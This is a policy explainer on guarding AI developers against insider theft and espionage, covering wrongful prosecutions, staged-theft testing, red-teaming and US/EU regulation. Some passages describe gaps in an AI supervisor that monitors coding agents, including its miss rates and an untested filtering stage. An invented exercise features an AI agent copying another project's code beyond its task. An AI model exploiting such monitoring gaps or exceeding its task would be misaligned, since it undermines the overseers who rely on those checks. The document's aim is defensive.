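A company is badly placed to make that judgement alone. It knows what the intruder did on its own systems, but the FBI may know that the same person has attacked other companies. An early, confidential conversation with the FBI need not lead to a public case, although the company can't be certain that the conversation will stay private.

### Sharing between companies

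A foreign intelligence service may use the same false consulting firm to approach researchers at several AI companies. If it contacts two people at each of six companies, there are 12 approaches to compare, but each company knows about two at most.

AI developers have one way to compare unexplained events through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. In March 2025 it announced that its members had agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities of advanced AI. Its members at the time were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, so the agreement left out xAI, among others. Sharing is voluntary, and there is little public information about how much members share or whether it has stopped any thefts.

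Companies can safely share the name of a fake firm, a phishing address or the design of a hidden recorder, but sharing the names of suspected employees is much riskier. A false accusation could be defamatory, and an agreement not to hire certain people could break competition law. In 2010 the US Justice Department accused six technology companies, including Apple and Google, of agreeing not to recruit each other's staff.

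Competitors also have commercial reasons to stay silent, since a detailed warning may reveal which project a spy was after. Law firms or the Forum's staff could remove these details before passing a warning on. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 gives companies some legal protection when they share technical signs of an attack. Congress let the Act lapse in 2025 and then revived it for short periods, so a company should check whether it is in force.

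### Sherry Chen

Sherry Chen, a hydrologist at the US National Weather Service, was born in China and became an American citizen in 1997. While visiting her family in Beijing in 2012, she met a former classmate who had become a vice minister for water resources. They talked for less than 20 minutes, mostly about a relative's contract dispute, but he also asked how the United States paid for dam repairs and how much water it had. Chen didn't know the answer to the second question and offered to look for it.

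Back in Ohio, Chen asked her supervisor for public sources and telephoned Deborah Lee at the Army Corps of Engineers. The Merit Systems Protection Board's *Xiafen Chen v. Department of Commerce* (2018), a ruling on her later dismissal, reproduces the email Lee sent a security officer that day. Lee called Chen a US citizen "but a Chinese national" and worried that a foreign interest was collecting the Corps' dam manuals. Chen had also used an office password to enter a restricted database of dams, which would have made the suspicion look stronger.

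The facts had a simpler explanation. A colleague, Ray Davis, kept the password in a binder for the whole office. He emailed it to Chen and sat with her for 11 minutes while they downloaded a file on Ohio dams, which were part of her river model. Everything she sent the vice minister was public, and she told him that only government users could access the database.

Agents interviewed her for about seven hours in June 2013, more than a year after these events. In October 2014 a grand jury indicted her on two counts of unauthorised access and two of lying to federal agents. The government dropped all four charges in March 2015.

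Chen's employer then fired her. The judge who heard her appeal reduced the penalty to a 15-day suspension, so the judge apparently upheld part of the workplace case, some of which concerned unrelated emails. The judge also criticised the agents for omitting from the file an interview in which Davis explained why Chen needed the database. In 2022 the government agreed to pay Chen more than $1.5 million, according to her lawyers in the ACLU's *In Historic Settlement, U.S. Government to Pay Wrongly Prosecuted Chinese American Scientist*.

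### Xiaoxing Xi

Armed FBI agents arrested Xiaoxing Xi, chair of Temple University's physics department, at his home in May 2015. Prosecutors had charged him with four counts of wire fraud, according to FEDagent's *Third Circuit Declines To Extend Bivens To Agent Conducting Counterintelligence Investigation*. They accused him of giving Chinese contacts information about a "pocket heater", superconductor technology owned by an American company.

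Xi's lawyer said the emails were about a device Xi had invented himself, not the pocket heater, and that the pocket heater's inventor had told the FBI agent this before the agent went ahead (Courthouse News). The case collapsed within months, after Xi's lawyers showed the government its mistake (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2023).

The Justice Department denied that the agent had fabricated evidence and argued that there was probable cause to charge Xi. In 2023 an appeals court revived Xi's claims against the government but not those against the agent, according to Justia's *Xi v. Haugen* (2023). The court did not decide whether Xi's allegations about the agent were true.

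### Safeguards against a wrong inference

| Safeguard | What it could have shown about Chen | What it could have shown about Xi |
|---|---|---|
| Outside technical review | She sent only public information, and the file suited her work | The emails described a different device |
| Written alternative explanation | She was answering a former classmate and updating her river model | He was discussing his own invention with colleagues |
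| Right to answer before a decision | Davis could confirm her account of the password | He could point out the differences before his arrest |

These safeguards would probably have caught both errors if the people making the decisions had received the results. Davis had already spoken to agents, and the inventor allegedly had too, so finding a knowledgeable witness was not enough. At a company, the technical reviewer should see the original documents and report directly to the panel. The investigator should have to include every interview in the file, even those that seem unimportant.

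Investigators should also ask whether they would find the same conduct suspicious in someone with a different background. Many hydrologists ask about dams, and physicists routinely email colleagues abroad. Two failed cases show how a vague concern can become a criminal charge when each new investigator relies on the last one's interpretation, though they cannot show how often suspicions of this kind are wrong.

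### A 72-hour exercise

A tabletop exercise lets the people who would run an investigation practise on an invented case. It takes about two hours. A facilitator reveals one fact at a time, and the group decides what to do before hearing the next.

| Hour | New fact | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (Friday, 18:00) | An engineer's account has copied 40 gigabytes of another project's code to her work laptop | Who should know, and which logs need saving? |
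| 3 | The login used her security key, and the logs show no data leaving the company | Cut her access, block outgoing transfers, or only watch? |
| 10 | She has a flight abroad on Monday night | Does this justify calling the FBI? |
| 20 | Her manager approved the trip in July, for a conference | Should the group reverse any earlier decision? |
| 24 | The code's owner knows of no reason for her to have it | Interview her now, or wait? |
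| 40 | An AI agent made the copy after she asked it to fix a failing test | What would show whether she intended it? |
| 64 (Monday, 10:00) | She says she did not know about the copy, and the laptop shows that nobody opened it | May she travel, and with which laptop? |
| 72 | The agent's full log supports her account | What should the company tell her, and what should it fix? |

Saving the logs and blocking transfers from the laptop within three hours would do little harm to an honest engineer. The flight makes the decision more urgent but is weak evidence of theft, particularly once the group learns that her manager approved it. These facts give no strong reason to call the FBI, though a transfer to an outside account on Sunday would change that. By Monday she should be free to travel with a clean laptop, while the company keeps the original.

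After each new fact, participants should each write down their estimate of the probability of theft before anyone speaks. If the estimates rise at hour 10 and barely fall at hour 20, the group may have become attached to its suspicion. A second group can play a version in which the log shows, at hour 40, that she told the agent to copy and rename the files. Both groups have the same facts until then, so if only one has suspended her by that point, the company's written rules probably leave too much to individual judgement.

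## Testing the protections and meeting outside requirements

A company has to stage attacks whose timing and method it knows to find out whether its monitoring would raise an alert. Real thefts can't show this, because they are rare and the company knows only about the ones it detects. A tabletop exercise can't either, because it tests only what people decide after an alert.

### Hired attackers

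A red team is a group that a company authorises to attack it. Red teams often start from the internet with no access, which tests defences against outsiders. To test defences against insiders, the company can give the team an ordinary engineer's laptop, login and badge and see how much it can take. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026), a guide from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, recommends also testing what an insider could do with help from a foreign intelligence service.

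A successful test attack proves that a route exists, but a failed one is much weaker evidence of security. A team with three weeks and $100,000 falls between RAND's attacker categories OC2 and OC3, so its failure is little evidence that the developer could stop a state agency that can spend a year and $10 million. Contracts may also forbid the team to bribe staff or touch suppliers' systems. A test with those limits would have missed the route that Cathedral Systems took into Anthropic through suppliers' software.

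The number of flaws a team finds depends on how long it looks, so it is a poor guide to how many remain. Two teams working separately can give a rough estimate of the total. Suppose one finds 12 flaws and the other finds 10, with four in common. The second team found a third of the first team's flaws. If it also found a third of all the flaws, there are about 30 (12 × 10 / 4), and the two teams have together found 18. The true total is probably higher, because both teams will tend to find the easy flaws, which increases the overlap and lowers the estimate.

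Even a short test can be useful. According to a blog commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), an employee of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks attacking the system that monitors Anthropic's AI agents. The tester found several new weaknesses, and Anthropic has since fixed some of them.

Companies also need to agree on how hard a red team must try before its failure to break in counts as evidence that the protections work. The leaders whom Gekker and colleagues consulted ranked specifications for top-tier red-teaming second for cost-effectiveness among the AI security priorities they considered. Three of the researchers work for Irregular, a company that sells red-teaming, and they disclose that the recommendation could expand its market. The ranking came from a wider group, but Irregular's staff helped design the interviews and the workshop.

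### Staged insider thefts

A staged theft needs a worthless target that looks valuable, such as a file of random numbers with the size and format of real weights. A trusted employee tries to take it, for example by uploading it to a personal account, with or without renaming and compressing it first, by sending it out slowly, or by asking an AI agent to copy it. Only two or three people should know about the test. The employee carries a letter from the company's lawyer, and someone who knows about the test stops it before colleagues call the FBI or confront the wrong person.

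Staged tests can expose failures that ordinary records don't show. In 2015 ABC News reported that undercover testers had got mock explosives or banned weapons past American airport screeners in 67 of 70 attempts. Tests can also falsely reassure if the defenders know what is coming. In 2004 the Energy Department's inspector general reported that two guards at the Y-12 nuclear weapons plant in Tennessee had seen computer simulations of mock attacks before the attacks took place. The inspector general considered the results unreliable. Test results at an AI company would be unreliable too if someone warned the analysts on duty.

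A company that stages 30 thefts and detects all of them can be 95% confident only that it misses less than about 10% of thefts like those it staged. This assumes the tests are independent. If the company misses a share m of such thefts, its chance of detecting all 30 is then (1 − m)^30, which falls to 5% when m is 9.5%.

| Staged thefts, all detected | Highest miss rate consistent with the result (95% confidence) |
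|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |

If the company misses one of the 30 tests, the limit rises to about 15%. The tests also have to differ from each other. Thirty uploads to the same storage service are little better than one, because a single rule will probably catch all of them or none.

The phrase "like those it staged" matters more than the percentage. If half of all real thefts are from memory and the company detects 2% of those, as in the earlier example, it would miss 49% of all thefts even if it detected every theft by copying. The company could not discover this by staging more uploads.

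Anthropic's Risk Report of February 2026 includes some results of this kind for an AI supervisor that looks for harmful actions by the company's coding agents. The supervisor detected all 37 simple attacks supplied by the UK's AI Security Institute and all five attacks that testers had written into records of real work. By the same calculation, it could still miss up to 8% of attacks like the 37 and up to 45% of attacks like the five. It detected 91% of 187 subtler attacks, which were entirely artificial.

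These figures describe only one stage of Anthropic's monitoring. The supervisor flagged about 10,000 items a week, a second model removed common false alarms, and a third summarised what was left. A researcher then read the summaries and about 20 full transcripts. Anthropic said it had not tested the second model in this way, so an attack that the supervisor flagged might not have reached a person. A company should count a staged theft as detected only when somebody recognises it and acts.

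### Planted unexplained events

The log of unexplained events also needs testing. A company can leave an unfamiliar device in a meeting room, start a job on the computing cluster under an account nobody owns, or ask a consultant to use a project's internal name at a conference. It can then check how many of these events reach the log and how quickly.

Suppose a developer plants 20 suspicious events as a test and employees report six, or 30%. With so few tests, the true reporting rate could be anywhere from about 12% to 54%. The developer can still use the result to estimate how many real events occurred. If employees reported 60 real events that year, about 200 probably occurred (60 / 0.30), though anything from 110 to 500 would fit. This assumes that real events are as easy to notice as planted ones, but a skilled questioner would be much harder to notice than a strange box under a table.

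Planted events can also damage the reporting system they test, because some employees who know about them will assume that a real recorder is another exercise and not report it. The company should plant only a few a year, ask employees to report everything even if they suspect an exercise, and thank those who do. It should not test staff with threats, seduction or fake offers of money, because the loss of trust would outweigh the value of the results.

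### Access counts and time to detection

Delaney and colleagues recommend reporting roughly how many employees and contractors have each type of access, such as sending a model questions, retraining it or accessing its weights. They also recommend a separate count for versions without the usual safety filters. These numbers take little effort to collect and are easy to compare between quarters.

A company can reduce the number of people it counts as having access without reducing the risk of theft. If it removes permanent access from 100 people but lets each of them get temporary access in two minutes, the count falls by 100, although theft is hardly any harder. The count should therefore include everyone who could get access within a day, and every AI agent that acts for them.

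Delaney and colleagues also treat a low number of flagged employees as evidence of safety, provided that vetting is thorough and deterrence is strong. But this number is informative only alongside the share of staged thefts that the same monitoring detected, because a programme with no monitoring would also flag no one.

Time to detection runs from the first copying until a person recognises the theft. Suppose a company stages ten thefts, detects six after 1, 1, 2, 2, 3 and 4 hours, and never detects the other four. The average for detected thefts is just over two hours, but the company detected only 60% of all the thefts within a day. The percentage is the better figure to report because it includes the undetected thefts.

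The time also has to be compared with how quickly someone could steal the secret. Two hours is excellent if a cap on outgoing data means that copying the weights out would take weeks, but it is too slow if they can be copied out in 13 minutes.

### The EU's Code of Practice

The most detailed outside requirements are in the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, whose Safety and Security chapter covers the most advanced models. Signing the Code is voluntary, but companies that do not sign must show in some other way that they comply with the EU's AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole Code in 2025, xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

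Under Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, each signatory sets a security goal that names "the threat actors that their security mitigations are intended to protect against". The goal must cover insiders, non-state outsiders and any other attackers the company expects, but it need not match any of RAND's levels. METR's *Safety Security Framework*, a template for company policies, called for measures "meeting at least RAND SL3 security goals". METR based an older version of its template on the third draft of the Code, so the Code's drafters may have dropped a fixed minimum before the final version. Companies now only have to explain how far their measures align with guidance such as RAND's.

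To guard against insider threats, the Code lists "background checks on employees and contractors" who have or might reasonably gain access to unreleased weights. It also lists training in recognising and reporting insider threats, isolated environments that stop a model from copying itself out, and checks of training data for tampering. Elsewhere it calls for a register of every place where weights are stored, alerts when someone copies them to an unmanaged device, and a review at least every six months of who is authorised to access them.

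Signatories must also test their protections, through "frequent red-teaming" and "periodic personnel integrity testing". Staged thefts would be one way to test integrity, but the measure sets no method or interval. The Code calls for outside security reviews only if the company's own expertise is inadequate, and the company will usually be the first to judge that. A company may replace any listed measure with another that achieves the same objective, if it justifies the change to the European AI Office.

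The Code has two large gaps as a safeguard against espionage and theft. Its specific protections are for model weights, so they largely don't cover training methods. It also exempts any model less capable than one whose weights are already free to download, which is reasonable because a thief would gain little from stealing such a model.

Signatories to the Code of Practice have five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving their model, including the theft of weights. The European Commission has been able to demand information, obtain access to models or order recalls since 2 August 2026, according to Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The AI Act also allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

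### American state laws and the White House accord

California's SB 53, the transparency law that also protects some whistleblowers, requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The framework must describe how the company protects the weights of unreleased models against "unauthorized modification or transfer by internal or external parties", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). It must also describe how the company uses third parties to assess risks and safeguards, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025). The company must follow its framework, and the state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a violation.

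The law lets each company decide how strong its protections should be. A developer risks penalties if it falls short of its own promises, so the more it promises, the harder it is to comply. That gives lawyers a reason to keep the framework vague.

Under SB 53, developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if people face immediate danger of death or serious injury. Theft of model weights counts as a critical safety incident only if it "results in death or bodily injury", according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee's *SB53 APCP Analysis* (2025). If a foreign state stole a company's most capable model, the company would therefore not have to report the theft under that provision unless it led to death or injury.

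New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The legislature first passed a version that required reasonable cybersecurity protections, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025). The later text is substantially identical to California's SB 53, and Delaney and colleagues point out that neither law sets a minimum standard for a company's plan. Both now mainly require a company to document its practices and follow them.

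Illinois' SB 315 concerns audits, which could make such plans more reliable because an auditor can compare a company's records with its promises. But an auditor who checks only whether the company followed its plan would pass a company with a weak plan. The value of an audit therefore depends on whether the auditor may also judge the plan and run tests.

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed a White House accord on AI. NDTV Profit reported that it covers internal controls and outside auditors. Trump called it "morally binding", but it is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court. Each company can decide what its controls should achieve and withdraw without legal penalty.

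Regulators have had little time to enforce these requirements, and the accord has no penalties. The Commission's powers are only months old, and New York's law is not yet in force. California's law has applied since January 2026, but there is little sign so far that the state has penalised a developer over its security.

### What the companies have promised

Anthropic's policy has been the most specific about which attackers it does not cover. In 2025, its ASL-3 standard covered criminal groups, terrorists, corporate espionage teams, and state programmes that attack many targets with general techniques. It excluded state programmes that specifically target Anthropic, and about ten non-state groups with resources close to a state's. It also excluded "sophisticated insiders", which it defined as people who have lasting access to systems that process model weights or can request temporary access.

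That definition excludes the insiders who could do the most harm and covers only those whose jobs give them no way to reach the weights. Anthropic changed the wording on 14 May 2025, about a week before it activated the standard, to make clear that sophisticated insiders and insiders working for a state were out of scope. The policy was less clear about employees of the cloud companies that run Anthropic's models, some of whom might have physical access to the machines.

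Anthropic replaced the policy in February 2026. The blogger thezvi writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the new version requires security against insider threats, refers to RAND's SL4, and recommends that the whole industry protect itself against insiders up to and including the chief executive. But the Risk Report of the same month still put sophisticated insiders and the most capable states out of scope for ASL-3, because stopping them "requires security investments beyond what we've currently achieved".

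The Risk Report also lists ten security controls, including limits on outgoing data, a second person's approval for access to weights, hardware security keys, and a rule that employees' devices can run only approved software. Privileged users of the cloud systems have to log in again every hour. These are sensible choices, but the report gives no results from attempts to defeat them.

Other companies have made broader or looser promises. Delaney and colleagues quote OpenAI's framework, which requires safeguards to withstand malicious actors "either internal or external". Google DeepMind's 2025 framework recommends security roughly in line with RAND's level 2 for some dangerous capabilities, rising to level 4 for models that could automate AI research. xAI wrote in August 2025 that its security was enough to stop a motivated attacker outside government from stealing critical information about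 its models. xAI says it discovered in the same month that Xuechen Li had copied confidential files to personal storage. If its allegations are true, its claim about security was wrong, at least for insiders.

*Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* (Stelling, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compares companies' practices with the Code's measures and is a useful starting point for comparing several developers. Commitments can change quickly. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), for example, lists six versions between September 2023 and April 2026.

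### Estimates of the levels that companies have reached

| Estimate | Who made it | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| A fictional leading company is at SL2 in late 2025 | The forecasters behind the scenario *AI 2027* | Their own judgement |
| Leading AI companies are at roughly SL3 | *Closing the AI Security Gap*, 2026 | Commentator's judgement |
| OpenAI and Anthropic are at or just below SL3 | Two unnamed people quoted by the Financial Times, December 2026 | Unknown; possibly inside knowledge |

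None of these estimates comes with a published test, and they may not be independent, because people who follow AI security read each other's work and talk to each other. Anthropic's own statements fit the last estimate fairly well. RAND's level 3 should stop insiders as well as crime syndicates, so a company that excludes its best-placed insiders from the threats it defends against has not fully reached that level.

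A single security level for a whole company also hides differences within it. The servers that hold the weights may meet level 3 while the office systems, where staff discuss training methods, meet level 1 or 2. Cathedral reached Anthropic's Slack messages but, according to Anthropic, not its weights. Outsiders assessing a company should ask for separate levels for weights and insights, the date of the last test, and a description of what the testers were allowed to do.

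Leading companies probably protect their model weights fairly well against criminals, less well against their own trusted staff, and not well enough against a capable state that makes stealing them a priority. The public evidence doesn't support a more precise conclusion.

### RAND's four models of oversight

The RAND report *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025) describes four ways to oversee the security of AI developers. They are based on a study of seven American systems for enforcing security rules, in sectors such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care, and on interviews with experts from government and industry.

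| Model | Who has to take part | Checks | Penalties | RAND's rating: security; burden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government-enforced standards | All high-risk developers, under a new law | Inspections, audits, government attack tests, quarterly risk reports | Graduated penalties, suspension of operations, public disclosure | High; heavy |
| Authorisation for federal use | Developers that want federal customers | Third-party audits, regular scans for flaws | Loss of authorisation | Medium; medium |
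| Industry certification | Developers that choose to join | Third-party audits, regular scans for flaws | Loss of certification, public disclosure | Medium-low; light |
| Self-regulation with government help | Nobody | None required | None | Low; light |

Under the last model, the government could still help companies by sharing intelligence, writing standards with them, and letting them use its attack tests and staff vetting. Mitch and colleagues think only government-enforced standards could be strict enough to stop attacks by states, because strict rules would drive companies away from the voluntary schemes. An industry scheme would probably be more lenient, but its rules might fit the work better and companies might follow them more willingly.

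The ratings are judgements about systems that do not yet exist for AI. The researchers leave the choice of system open, arguing that it depends on how much harm someone expects from advanced AI and whether the market already gives companies enough reason to protect it. The market may not, since companies bear only part of the harm from a theft.

The report also finds that such systems work less well if any of four parts is weak: a competent overseer, clear security requirements, a way to check compliance, and penalties. SB 53 and RAISE have penalties but no minimum requirements. The EU's Code has fuller requirements, but each company chooses which attackers it will defend against. The White House accord, which has outside auditors but no legal force, is closest to self-regulation.

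### Fixed standards, ageing rules and secrecy

Supporters of fixed standards argue that nobody can check a promise to take reasonable care, whereas an auditor can quickly check whether every administrator uses a security key. A shared minimum would also reduce the advantage a company gains by spending less on security than its rivals. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, wants federal agencies to have the power to set and enforce such minimums for AI.

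The main objection is that lists of controls go out of date. A law written in 2022 might have required companies to patch serious flaws within 30 days, but some attackers now need less than a day to exploit them. Anthropic dropped the lists of required controls from its earlier policy because it found them "overly rigid". But Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* also credits the old policy with pushing the company to build stronger safeguards. Its example is filters that block dangerous requests, not protection against theft, but it suggests that a demanding commitment can work even if some details are wrong.

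Vague laws can also become outdated. SB 53 acknowledges that this may happen to it, but Americans for Responsible Innovation complains that it only requires an agency to report on the problem each year. The EU's Code handles the problem better by stating an objective, listing a measure that achieves it, and allowing a substitute. This makes compliance harder to check, because somebody has to judge whether the substitute is as good.

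A standard could require companies to pass tests instead of listing the security products they must use. For example, a regulator could require a company to detect at least 28 of 30 varied staged thefts within a day, and let it choose its tools. The regulator could add new kinds of theft each year without rewriting the law. Companies would still be tempted to prepare for the specific thefts in the test, so an outside team would have to choose the methods and keep them secret. Nobody has tried this with AI developers, but it would measure a company's ability to detect theft more directly than checking for required products does.

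Customers, investors and the public can't judge protections they know nothing about, but a dishonest employee can learn from a detailed description which routes nobody watches. Delaney and colleagues therefore recommend that companies give regulators the details about insiders in a confidential annex. Anthropic already withholds an appendix and part of the description of its two-person rule from its February report, and the specific weaknesses of its agent monitoring from the public version of its August report.

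Secrecy can also protect a company from embarrassment, and outsiders cannot tell whether that is why a company has withheld information. Even partial openness has some value. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi (2026) found some of the new information in the August report alarming but thought better of the company for disclosing facts it could have withheld.

Documents that a company gives to a regulator can still be stolen, because regulators get hacked too. In January 2024 intruders broke into a system at CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, that held security assessments of American chemical plants. CISA found no evidence that they had copied anything, but warned the plants that it could not rule this out. A regulator that holds records of every leading AI company's security weaknesses would be a target for the states that want to steal model weights. It could reduce this risk by inspecting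 the most sensitive documents on the companies' premises and keeping only its conclusions.

A company can reasonably publish its test results and keep its methods confidential. It can state how many thefts it staged, how many it detected within a day, who chose the tests, and roughly how many people can access the weights, without revealing which rule detected each theft. A high miss rate might encourage an attacker, so the company could delay publication by a few months while it fixes the worst failures, but it should give the regulator the figures immediately.
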